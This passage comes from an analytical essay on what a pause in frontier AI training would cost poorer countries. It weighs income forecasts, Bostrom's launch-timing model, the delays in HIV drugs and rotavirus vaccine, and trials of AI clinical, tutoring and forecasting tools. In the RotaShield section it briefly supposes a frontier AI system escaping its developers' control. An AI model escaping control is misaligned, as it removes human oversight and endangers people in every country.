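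The percentages in the table are probably too high for both groups because they were calculated as if a year without frontier progress would delay the whole takeoff by a year. About a decade of the 15-year takeoff is spent building power supplies and factories and reorganising firms. Much of that work could continue during a halt in training, so frontier economies would have a c of their own.

### The same year under smaller forecasts

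Most economists expect growth far below 18%. Using Acemoglu's method, Schindler and colleagues estimate that AI would add only 0.4% to sub-Saharan Africa's GDP over ten years under current conditions. The estimate is low partly because about 77% of jobs in the region have little exposure to AI, compared with 45% in Europe.

In a high-adoption scenario, the gain rises to 4.0%. If that gain builds up evenly over ten years, a one-year delay leaves incomes 0.4% lower in each of those years. Incomes then catch up, because the forecast is for a one-time rise rather than permanently faster growth. Someone living on $1,000 a year would lose about $4 a year, or $40 in all.

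A frontier halt might delay even less than that. The high-adoption scenario raises productivity by 2.1%, of which 0.2 points come from current conditions, 0.8 from faster adoption, 0.8 from agriculture, and 0.3 from AI becoming useful in more kinds of work. Extra investment accounts for the rest of the 4.0%. Only the 0.3 points clearly depend on more capable AI. If a halt delayed that part alone, the same person would lose about $6 in all. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since better models should also give farmers better advice.

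*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) describes an IMF model that gives a similar forecast for the whole world. In the model's more optimistic scenario, according to Wingender, AI raises output over ten years by 5.4% in the United States, 3.0–3.5% in emerging markets and 2.7% in low-income countries. A year's delay would then cost Americans about 0.54% of their income each year and people in low-income countries about 0.27%, half as much in proportion. In this forecast, people in low-income countries would not wait ten years before losing income.

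In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey led by the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how fast the American economy would grow if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. For 2045–49, the median forecast of annual growth was 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among AI experts. Without that assumption, economists expected 2.5%. On average, economists gave AI advancing that fast a 14% chance.

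The survey did not cover poorer countries. The table assumes they eventually get the same boost as the United States, measured from the 2% baseline in Latham-Proença's model.

| Forecast | What AI adds | Income lost per year after a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Schindler and colleagues, current conditions | 0.4% over ten years | 0.04% |
| Wingender, low-income countries | 2.7% over ten years | 0.27% |
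| Schindler and colleagues, high adoption | 4.0% over ten years | 0.4% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress | 1.5 points of growth a year | 1.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts, rapid progress | 3.3 points of growth a year | 3.2% |
| Latham-Proença, half of human tasks automated | 5.7 points of growth a year | 5.5% |
| Latham-Proença, all human tasks automated | 16 points of growth a year | 14.8% |

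The largest loss is 370 times the smallest. Even with full automation, the loss ranges from 7.7% if growth peaks at 10% a year to 24% if it peaks at 30%. If the takeoff lasts 30 years instead of 15, poorer countries are only 5% below their no-pause income in year 25.

Coefficient Giving replies to the sceptics that the smaller forecasts allow for regulation and other bottlenecks, which the model deliberately leaves out. It adds that people who expected powerful AI have had a better forecasting record over the past five years than those who doubted it. That record concerns what AI can do, however, and Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect the economy. Faster progress in AI therefore does not settle which row of the table is right. An IMF workshop similarly suggested that energy shortages and work that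 requires someone to be physically present could keep overall growth modest, even if AI became extremely productive at the tasks it can do (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*).

These losses exclude any harm a pause would prevent, but the forecasts imply how much it would have to prevent to offset them. With full automation and c at zero, a one-year halt costs poorer countries about 5% of all the income they would receive over 25 years. The halt would offset that loss if it lowered by about five percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all of that income. With the IMF's high-adoption forecast, a reduction of about 0.2 points would be enough. To justify a pause, people who expect the most from AI therefore need to believe it prevents much more harm, although they often also think the risks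 are greater.

### Robots, unfinished catch-up and trade

The model assumes that robots will do most physical work, from cooking to construction, almost as well as people. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point matters much less if they can't. In that case, growth in the most advanced economies would level off early, and countries with many young workers could specialise in goods that still require manual labour. These countries would lose less income from a delay to their own automation, but a pause would also delay the growth of a rich customer base for their goods.

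Robotics also complicates the pause calculation, because its progress may not depend on frontier AI. Bayesian Investor expects a halt to slow robotics only a little, reasoning that today's AI is nearly general enough and that most of the remaining work is ordinary engineering. If so, a one-year halt would delay the automation of physical work by much less than a year.

Another objection is to the model's assumption that poorer countries eventually complete the same curve as rich ones. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, pointed out that many never have. Large parts of the world still lack full access to electricity, generations after rich countries got it. Coefficient Giving accepts that the model is probably too optimistic here, but replies that a lower ceiling in poor countries would strengthen its main point, since they would fall even further behind.

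A lower ceiling on automation reduces the income a country loses from a pause. A country that will only ever automate half of its human tasks eventually loses 5.5% of its income from a year's delay, instead of 14.8%. So someone who believes AI will leave poor countries behind because they will automate less should also expect a pause to take less from those countries.

The model also leaves out trade. A pause could reduce sales for exporters of minerals and electronics well before the ten years in the table of losses are up. Coefficient Giving expects AI-driven growth to increase demand for minerals, energy and tourism, but doubts that this would narrow the gap between rich and poor countries much. It sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry would become more competitive once machines can sew in China. A pause would also postpone Ethiopia's competition from those machines.

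Lower borrowing costs could offset part of the loss. Barhoumi and colleagues note that if investors expect AI to bring rapid growth, real interest rates may rise before the growth arrives, which would hurt governments with large debts. They find little sign of this in current rates. If rates did rise this way, a pause could reduce an indebted African government's borrowing costs many years before the country lost any income from its own delayed automation.

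## Which health gains would be delayed, and who would miss them?

Income figures leave out the people who would die waiting for a delayed treatment. More capable AI might help researchers find drugs for ageing and chronic disease, or vaccines and drugs for infections. It might also help health workers make better use of existing medicines. These gains would go to different patients in different countries, and a pause in frontier AI would not delay them all by the same amount.

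### Who dies of what

Europeans die at a higher rate than Africans. The table uses UN projections for 2026 from *All countries*, a data page of INED, the French demographic institute. The last column multiplies each population by its death rate.

| | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Share aged 65 or over | Life expectancy at birth | Deaths a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7.5 | 3.8% | 64.4 years | about 33,000 |
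| Europe | 11.4 | 21.4% | 79.6 years | about 23,000 |
| World | 7.7 | 10.6% | 73.8 years | about 175,000 |

Europe's death rate is higher because its population is older, not because its people are less healthy. These crude rates aren't adjusted for age, so an older population has a higher rate even if its people are just as healthy at every age, as Our World in Data's *Death rate* explains. Japan has 13 deaths per 1,000 people and Malawi has 5, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Deaths per 1,000 Population*, but at any given age, a Malawian is more likely to die that year than a Japanese person.

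Young children, by contrast, are more likely to die in poor countries. About 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, 58% of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Health Organization's news release *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) shows that low-income countries have 17% of the world's births and 31% of these deaths, while high-income countries have 10% of births and 1% of deaths. A baby born in a low-income country is therefore roughly 18 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country.

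Causes of death change steadily with income. The next table draws on WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026), which covers deaths in 2023. "Communicable" here includes infections and conditions of pregnancy, birth and poor nutrition.

| Country group | Communicable causes among the top ten | Main killers |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 7 | Pneumonia and other lower respiratory infections |
| Lower-middle-income | 4 | Heart disease, stroke, chronic lung disease |
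| Upper-middle-income | 2 | Heart disease |
| High-income | 1 | Heart disease, stroke, dementia |

### Ageing and chronic disease

A delay in anti-ageing medicine would probably affect older, richer populations before it affected the poorest countries. Only 3.3% of people in low-income countries were 65 or older in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Population ages 65 and above for Low Income Countries*, so few of them would be candidates for such a treatment this decade. If the treatment took 20 years to arrive, more of them would be old by then.

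The inference fails for middle-income countries, where most people in the developing world live. Heart disease and stroke killed about 16.3 million people in 2023. Only 3.4 million of them, or 21%, lived in high-income countries, which have about 17% of the world's people. In lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India and Nigeria, deaths from heart disease, stroke and chronic lung disease have each roughly doubled since 2000, and deaths from diabetes have more than tripled.

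Existing drugs could help many of these patients, though. Only about one in five adults with high blood pressure has it under control, although the standard pills are old and cheap. A delay in new heart drugs would harm a patient in Lagos less than the table of causes suggests if existing drugs would have kept that patient alive. Dementia fits the original claim better, because existing drugs do little for it. It is the third leading cause of death in high-income countries, and low-income countries have few people old enough to develop it.

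### Bostrom's argument for an early launch

The most detailed argument that delay would lead to deaths concerns treatments for ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive counted. He has long written about the risks of advanced AI and does not deny them here. But he starts from the premise that 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, so he compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

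The simplest version of the argument needs two numbers. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once raises average remaining life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below 97%. If the treatment added only 20 years, the threshold would drop to 33%.

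Waiting may still be worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), p the risk from launching today and r the rate at which that risk falls. The best delay in years is then

*t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]*

and zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a 20% risk that shrinks by a fifth each year, the answer is 3.2 years. Bostrom adds discounting, quality of life and safety testing in later versions, and most of them favour a delay of months or a few years. He suggests moving quickly until AI is capable enough and then perhaps pausing briefly before releasing it widely.

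These models use global averages. Later in the paper, Bostrom considers differences between people and argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. On a prioritarian view, the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain, and the old and sick may die before the odds improve.

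Bostrom considers the objection that poor countries can wait because their populations are young. He replies that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their youth does not make up for their shorter lives. But his own shortcut for estimating remaining years gives the opposite result. He subtracts the world's median age from its life expectancy at birth to get 40 years. In low-income countries, life expectancy is 64.7 years, according to the World Bank's *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for Low Income Countries*, and the median age is about 19, so the same calculation gives 46 years. In Europe, where the median age is about 43, it gives about 37.

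The shortcut is crude, since anyone who has survived childhood can expect to outlive the average newborn. But correcting for that would add more years in poor countries, where child deaths lower the average most. With these numbers and the same 20% risk, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of 2.9 years for Europeans and 3.8 years for people in low-income countries. So if only remaining years count, people in poor countries should be willing to wait slightly longer than people in rich ones.

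Access to treatment makes a bigger difference. Bostrom assumes in his models that everyone gets the new medicine when superintelligence arrives, and he sets aside the question of which countries would benefit more. But a treatment might take decades to reach a clinic in Niger, whereas a catastrophe would kill people everywhere at once. The next table extends his simplest model to allow for this delay, and gives the highest risk of universal death at which an immediate launch still raises a group's remaining life expectancy.

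| Group | Treatment raises life expectancy to 1,400 years | Treatment adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| World average | 97% | 33% |
| Europe | 97% | 35% |
| Low-income countries, treatment arrives at launch | 97% | 30% |
| Low-income countries, treatment arrives 20 years later | 95% | 22% |
| Low-income countries, 20 years later and half never get it | 91% | 12% |

If the gain is 1,400 years of life, slow and patchy access hardly changes how much risk people should accept. If it is a more ordinary medical advance, people in low-income countries should accept about a third of the risk that Europeans should. People who will never get the treatment should accept no risk for its sake. Bostrom says poorer people could also gain more in quality of life, which would favour an earlier launch, but that gain also depends on access.

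His model also makes short delays look deadlier than they are. A constant death rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, or about 570,000 a day, more than three times the 170,000 in his premise. Real death rates are low at first and rise with age. Using them would lengthen the best delay, especially for young populations.

### How long HIV drugs took to reach Africa

The history of HIV treatment makes twenty years plausible, even for a drug that saves lives. Combinations of antiretroviral drugs came into use in rich countries in 1996, and AIDS deaths in the United States fell by nearly half the following year. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the roughly four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were taking them.

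Lower prices and foreign money ended the wait for HIV drugs. Cipla, an Indian manufacturer, offered a generic combination for $350 per patient per year in 2001. The Global Fund, which pools donors' money to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, started work in 2002, and the United States announced its own large programme in 2003. By 2010, 14 years after the drugs transformed care in rich countries, about five million people in the region were on treatment, roughly half of those eligible at the time. WHO reports that HIV deaths in low-income countries were 62% lower in 2023 than in 2000.

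If the drugs had come a year later, in 1997, American patients would have lost a full year of treatment. Africans might have lost anywhere from nothing to a year, because their wait depended on generic manufacturers, campaigners and donors, who might have acted in the same years anyway. A drug that AI helps to discover would face much the same obstacles, so poor patients would lose a full year to a pause only if the date of discovery determined when they got treatment.

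The comparison is much weaker for AI that people use directly, such as a chatbot, because it doesn't need to be shipped or kept cold. On the other hand, nobody can copy a secret AI model the way a generic manufacturer could copy an HIV pill once it knew the chemistry. The value of HIV drugs to African patients was also known from the start, while the value of the next generation of AI to them is still unknown.

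### Infections and neglected diseases

A delay in vaccines would seem to hurt poor countries most, because infections kill so many of their children. The nine leading infectious diseases cause 54% of deaths under age five in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 9% in Europe and Northern America. Malaria alone causes 17% of deaths between the ages of one month and five years, or about 440,000 a year.

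If AI helped researchers design a malaria vaccine that prevented half of the remaining deaths, and it reached half of the children who needed it, each year of delay would lead to about 110,000 more deaths. A five-month delay would lead to about 46,000, and a three-day delay to about 900. These estimates apply only if a delay in frontier AI means that children get the vaccine later by the same amount of time. The numbers would be much lower if researchers could do the same work with existing AI, or if clinical trials and funding held up the vaccine for longer than its design did.

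Researchers would also have to be working on the disease. Rethink Priorities attributes 12% of the global disease burden to neglected diseases, which get less than 1% of research spending. That 12% probably includes malaria and tuberculosis, because the diseases on WHO's list of neglected tropical diseases, such as sleeping sickness and river blindness, cause a much smaller share. On these figures, other diseases get at least 13 times as much research money relative to the burden they cause.

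If AI sped up all medical research equally and funding stayed where it is, less than 1% of the extra research would go to neglected diseases, so a pause would take little from patients who have them. That share might rise, however, because a charity that cannot afford a drug programme at today's prices might afford several if AI made the early stages much cheaper. Patients with neglected diseases could then gain more from AI than their current share of spending suggests, and lose more from a delay.

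Poor countries could save far more children with existing tools. UNICEF projects 27.3 million deaths under the age of five before 2030 on current trends. If every country had the average death rate of high-income countries, 17.4 million of those children would live. Rich countries achieve that rate with vaccines, antibiotics, clean water and skilled care at birth. In Southern Asia, which has a quarter of the world's under-five deaths, most of these deaths result from complications in the first month of life, such as premature birth and lack of oxygen during delivery. Hospitals in rich countries already treat most of these complications successfully.

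Poorer countries would bear most of the burden of a delay in new vaccines and diagnostic methods, but only where their patients need something that hasn't been invented yet. Existing vaccines, antibiotics and rehydration salts can already prevent or treat pneumonia and diarrhoea, and the main problem is getting them to the people who need them.

### A safety decision that cost poor countries a vaccine

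In 1999 an American safety decision left poor countries without a vaccine they had strong reason to want. The United States had licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, in August 1998. Within a year doctors had reported cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Later estimates put the risk at about one in 10,000 vaccinated infants. Health authorities told doctors to stop using the vaccine in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

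The decision was easy to defend in the United States, where rotavirus killed 20 to 40 children a year, or at most about one in 100,000. Worldwide, it killed more than 400,000 children a year, or roughly 30 in every 10,000 born, and nearly all of these deaths were in poorer countries. If the vaccine had prevented half of them, it would have saved about 15 lives and caused one bowel obstruction for every 10,000 children vaccinated. Even if every obstruction had been fatal, as it might be far from a surgeon, the vaccine would have saved many more children than it killed.

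The manufacturer had stopped selling the vaccine, and health ministers in poorer countries could hardly offer children something that American doctors had stopped giving, even though their countries were free in theory to choose differently. Two replacements reached the market in 2004 and 2006, after trials that each enrolled more than 60,000 infants to check for the same side effect. WHO recommended rotavirus vaccines for all countries in 2009, and low-income African countries began using them routinely from 2011.

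The withdrawal did not cause all of that delay. RotaShield was expensive, and new vaccines often took more than a decade to reach poor countries anyway. The extra years also allowed large trials that made the replacements easier to trust. Still, the people who decided on the withdrawal were weighing the risks and benefits for American infants, and an AI pause agreed on by the United States and China could likewise neglect the effects on poor countries.

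RotaShield differs from AI mainly in who bears the risk. The vaccine could harm only the children who received it, so Bangladesh could have accepted the risk for its own children without endangering anyone else's. If a frontier AI system helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developers' control, the damage will spread beyond the countries that wanted the system. A poor country therefore has an interest in the safety of AI that it will never use. The trade-off over RotaShield was also much easier to measure. Epidemiologists could count deaths from rotavirus and cases of intussusception, while the risks and medical benefits of future AI are both forecasts. And the withdrawal of RotaShield removed an existing product, whereas most proposals for an AI pause leave existing models in use.

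### AI in the clinic

Existing models could improve care now, and that may be where poor countries have the most to gain. The shortage of doctors is only part of the problem. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already seen a health worker. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a reason to test AI in clinics.

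Most of the evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, a chain of private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult tool checks what the officer types into the patient's record and warns of possible mistakes. The officer can ignore the warnings.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large study, run by staff of Penda and OpenAI. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. According to OpenAI, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Fewer errors should mean healthier patients, but many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does.

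Agweyu and colleagues tested the tool's effect on patients in a randomised trial between April and July 2025. They assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

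The tool improved some of the officers' work. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes satisfactory in the AI group. But officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or at detecting high blood pressure in adults and malnutrition in children. The AI cost about four cents per patient, not counting computers, training and support, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. If the best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, using the tool in a million visits would prevent 5,000 failures for about $40,000 in AI fees.

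Some patients may benefit greatly even if the average outcome barely changes. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Such cases are too rare to show up among 10,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. Only six patients died during the trial, which excluded emergencies.

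The trial may also have understated what AI could do elsewhere. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback, so there were fewer mistakes to catch than in a badly run clinic. GPT-4o was also well behind the best models by the time the results came out in 2026. But a rural public clinic may lack the computers, electricity and medicines that the tool depends on.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged 918 to be safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers fully followed 195 of the warnings, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 cases. A more accurate model could prevent most of the 42 bad warnings, but there was more to gain from getting officers to act on the good ones. Training, supervision and better design could all help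 with that during a pause.

A pause would delay more ambitious systems, which might order tests and manage common illnesses where there is no clinical officer. Neither Penda study tested such a system, so the small average effect in Nairobi is a poor guide to how much patients would lose from the delay.

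## Could poor countries keep gaining from existing AI during a pause?

Most proposals for a pause would leave today's models in use, and most people in poor countries have barely started to use them. On this argument, poor countries could still gain a lot from existing models while frontier developers wait. For example, if a district in Sierra Leone needs five years to bring an existing AI tutor into all its schools, its pupils would lose nothing during those years from a two-year halt in frontier training.

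The stock of existing AI delays the loss from a pause but doesn't prevent it. If the district would have switched to a better tutor in its sixth year, the pause delays the switch until the eighth, unless the district uses the time to speed up its own preparations. The argument also depends on existing models being useful and staying affordable in poor countries.

### Trials with older models

Some of the clearest gains come from schools. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*) tested an AI English tutor in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Students of about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, in twelve 90-minute sessions after school. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the students on task. A lottery among volunteers decided who got a place. Students who won a place later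 scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. They also did better on the regular end-of-year exam, which covered much more material than the sessions.

But the winners also got up to 18 hours of extra supervised study, so the chatbot may not explain all of their gains. A trial in Sierra Leone avoided this problem by giving both groups the same number of lesson hours. For Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers randomly chose half of 48 maths classrooms to use Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons, while the other half had only ordinary lessons. After about two months, pupils in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, with an uncertainty range from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm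 wrote and scored the tests. The main analysis covers 1,423 of the 1,763 pupils who enrolled, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026).

Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro, the models in the Sierra Leone trial, are at least two years newer than GPT-4, but the gain per hour was about the same in both countries, roughly 0.02 standard deviations. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect of 0.36 among about 500 students in Ghana who spent an hour a week with an older AI maths tutor on WhatsApp. The subjects and tests differ too much to rank the tools, but nothing in these results suggests that pupils needed a better model before they could learn.

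Teachers in Sierra Leone found even a weaker model useful. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers sent to a WhatsApp chatbot over 17 months. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4. Other teachers, who did not know where each text came from, found inaccurate information in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of web search results for the same questions. But the median teacher asked only about three questions a month, and by the 17th month about a quarter of teachers were still active. The study measured teachers' questions and the quality of the answers, not whether pupils learned more.

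Business advice from AI had mixed effects in Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs from May to November 2023 and gave a random half of them a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%, although chance could explain that gain. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. For example, a struggling owner might follow a generic suggestion to cut prices, while a stronger one might pick an idea that suits the shop. More than half of the participants had finished college, so the average Kenyan trader may need more help choosing which advice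 to follow.

In the largest programme, India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts by text message to 38 million farmers in 2025, giving the odds that the monsoon would reach their area in each of the coming weeks. A farmer who plants after a false start to the rains can lose the crop. The forecasts had to improve on what farmers already knew, including that the rains had not yet come. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a region still dry on June 26. Based on past onset dates alone, the chance of onset in the next week is 9%, but accounting for the dry weeks so far raises it to 42%.

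At longer range, the AI weather models could not beat this updated baseline by themselves, so the team combined two of them, Google's NeuralGCM and the European AIFS, with Indian rainfall records. One week ahead, the combined forecast had about 15% less error than the baseline on a standard score for probability forecasts. It also predicted the unusual pause in the 2025 monsoon, which lasted almost three weeks.

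The benefit to farmers is less certain than the accuracy of the forecast. In government phone surveys in two states, 31–52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*, but these surveys had no comparison group. An earlier randomised trial provides better evidence. Farmers in that trial spent 34% more on their crops before harvest if the forecast predicted a longer season than they had expected (Innovation Commission, 2025). The economist Michael Kremer, who helped to lead the Indian project, says in the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination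 to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in Odisha in which both groups received texts and only one also got voice calls. That comparison measures the value of the calls, so it will not settle Kremer's figure.

| Programme | AI used | Result | Age of the AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher chatbot, Sierra Leone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fewer inaccurate answers than web search; effect on pupils unknown | Nearly 4 years |
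| Business advice, Kenya | GPT-4 | No average effect; weaker businesses did worse | Nearly 4 years |
| English tutoring, Nigeria | GPT-4 | +0.23 standard deviations | Nearly 4 years |
| Maths lessons, Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | +0.26 standard deviations | 1 to 2 years |
| Monsoon forecasts, India | NeuralGCM and AIFS | More accurate forecasts; effect on harvests unknown | About 2 years |

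The chatbots ran on models that were at or near the frontier when they came out, so they now trail it by roughly their age. Weather models have their own frontier. They can run on a desktop computer, and a pause aimed at general-purpose AI would probably not affect them. The draft treaty, for example, exempts narrow applications.

### The case for adopting AI instead of building it

The World Bank recommends this kind of tool to most developing countries. Its October 2026 paper *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* says that technology is no longer the biggest bottleneck, because cloud services have made powerful AI cheap and widely available. Countries differ more in whether firms and officials can use it. Small AI reduces what users need. An Indian farmer needs only a phone that receives texts, while someone else runs the weather model. Björkegren and colleagues found that an answer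 from the Sierra Leonean chatbot uses 0.8 kilobytes of data, compared with about 2,500 for the average web page. That saves users money where they buy data by the megabyte.

Cost is another reason for poor countries to adopt existing AI instead of building their own. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (November 2026) notes that many governments already have large debts and often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. It recommends that they improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use AI productively. According to Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan likewise thinks that the gains will come from "adoption and diffusion" and that low- and middle-income countries should stay out of the race to build the biggest model.

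A government that follows this advice would act much the same with or without a pause. But the advice assumes that someone else keeps supplying the models. To teachers, the Sierra Leonean chatbot is small AI, because it works within WhatsApp and answers in simple language, yet it relies on a large model that OpenAI runs in a distant data centre. When OpenAI released a better and cheaper model, the chatbot's developers switched to it.

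### Power, connections, data and skills

A pause would not bring electricity to schools that lack it, but countries could keep extending their power grids during one. In 2020, only 34% of Sierra Leone's secondary schools had electricity and 8% had internet access. Among primary schools, the figures were 6% and 1%. The Nigerian trial took place only in schools that already had computer labs, so its result is a poor guide to what the same programme would do in schools without them. Even in the trial schools, power cuts and lost connections were common.

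In sub-Saharan Africa, 85% of people live in areas with mobile internet coverage, but only 37% use the internet. People who limit their use most often cite the cost of data as the reason. The World Bank counts about 900 million people in the region who are still offline.

Data shortages limit the usefulness of even free models. The Indian forecasts depended on more than a century of rainfall records, which the team used to correct the AI models and to work out what farmers already expected. A country with few rain gauges could download the same two models but could not adapt them as well. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* notes that agricultural AI trained on large industrial farms often fails on smallholdings. Most successful uses of AI in poorer countries are still isolated pilots.

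Skills affect who benefits once the equipment is in place. In the Sierra Leonean maths trial, pupils gained 0.195 standard deviations more for each standard deviation higher they started. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started the same distance below would gain only about 0.06. De Simone and colleagues also found larger gains among stronger students, and in Kenya the owners of weak businesses did worse. Google and Fab AI do not expect more accurate models alone to close this gap. They suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills hold weaker pupils back.

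These obstacles make the unused benefits of existing AI last longer, but they also reduce what a country gains from them each year. A village that will not have electricity until 2036 would lose little from an AI pause in 2027, because it had little to gain from AI that year even without a pause.

### How frontier progress makes older abilities cheaper

The strongest objection to the unused-benefit argument is that poor countries can use older abilities largely because the frontier has moved on. In 2023, ChatGPT's $20 monthly subscription was equal to 52% of a month's GDP per head in Sierra Leone, according to *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023). Björkegren and colleagues tracked what it would cost to answer teachers' questions through a chatbot, including mobile data:

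| | Cost per thousand |
|---|---|
| AI answers, early 2022 | $30.70 |
| AI answers, 2023 | $2.38 |
| AI answers, 2024 | $0.30 |
| Web pages from a search | $2.41 |

The chatbot became 87% cheaper than web search. At early 2022 AI prices, it would have cost almost 13 times as much as web search. Mobile data makes up less than a tenth of a cent of each AI figure, so nearly all of the fall came from the price of the AI itself.

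The price of an answer halved about every four months over this period. At that rate, a 25-fold wage gap would delay a tool's adoption in the poorer country by only about a year and a half. If a pause slowed progress so that the price halved once a year, the delay would be 4.6 years.

For simple questions, though, most of this benefit has already arrived. The average teacher in the study asked eight questions a month, which would cost about a quarter of a cent at the 2024 price. A further fall in price would hardly matter to a school, but it would matter for agents that plan and carry out long tasks. A job that needs 10,000 times as much text as one answer would cost $3 at the same price per word, or two and a half hours' pay at Kenya's minimum wage. Björkegren similarly distinguishes basic AI, which retrieves information, from frontier AI, which uses tools and completes tasks with many steps.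 Poor countries can already afford basic AI, but a pause could keep frontier AI expensive for longer.

AI prices would probably keep falling for a while during a pause. Developers can train a small, cheap model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation, and they could keep doing this with existing large models. Chips would also improve unless the pause restricted them. But companies would face less pressure to cut the price of an old model if no better one were coming. The draft treaty's ban on research into more efficient training would slow the fall further. Nobody has observed prices while the most advanced models stopped improving, so how much the fall would slow is a guess.

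The Center for Global Development has found in its work with AI projects that the leading speech-recognition systems still do worse in minority languages. Before people can rely on these systems, someone has to collect local recordings and adapt the models. That work could continue during a pause in frontier training, as long as the rules allowed developers to adapt existing models. But a stronger general model often needs less adaptation and makes fewer mistakes. If a pause delayed a model that would have handled Krio or Hausa well from the start, local developers would have more to do.

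Open-weight models offer some protection, because anyone with suitable hardware can keep running them and several companies can compete to offer the same model. In late 2025 the best ones, most of them Chinese, were on average about three months behind the best closed models on a broad index of test results. If a pause stopped only models beyond the present frontier, open-weight developers could use it to catch up. Within a year, users in poor countries might then have open-weight models nearly as good as the best AI in the world. This would be a one-time gain, and a training limit as low as the draft treaty's would prevent it.

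### How long the unused benefit would last

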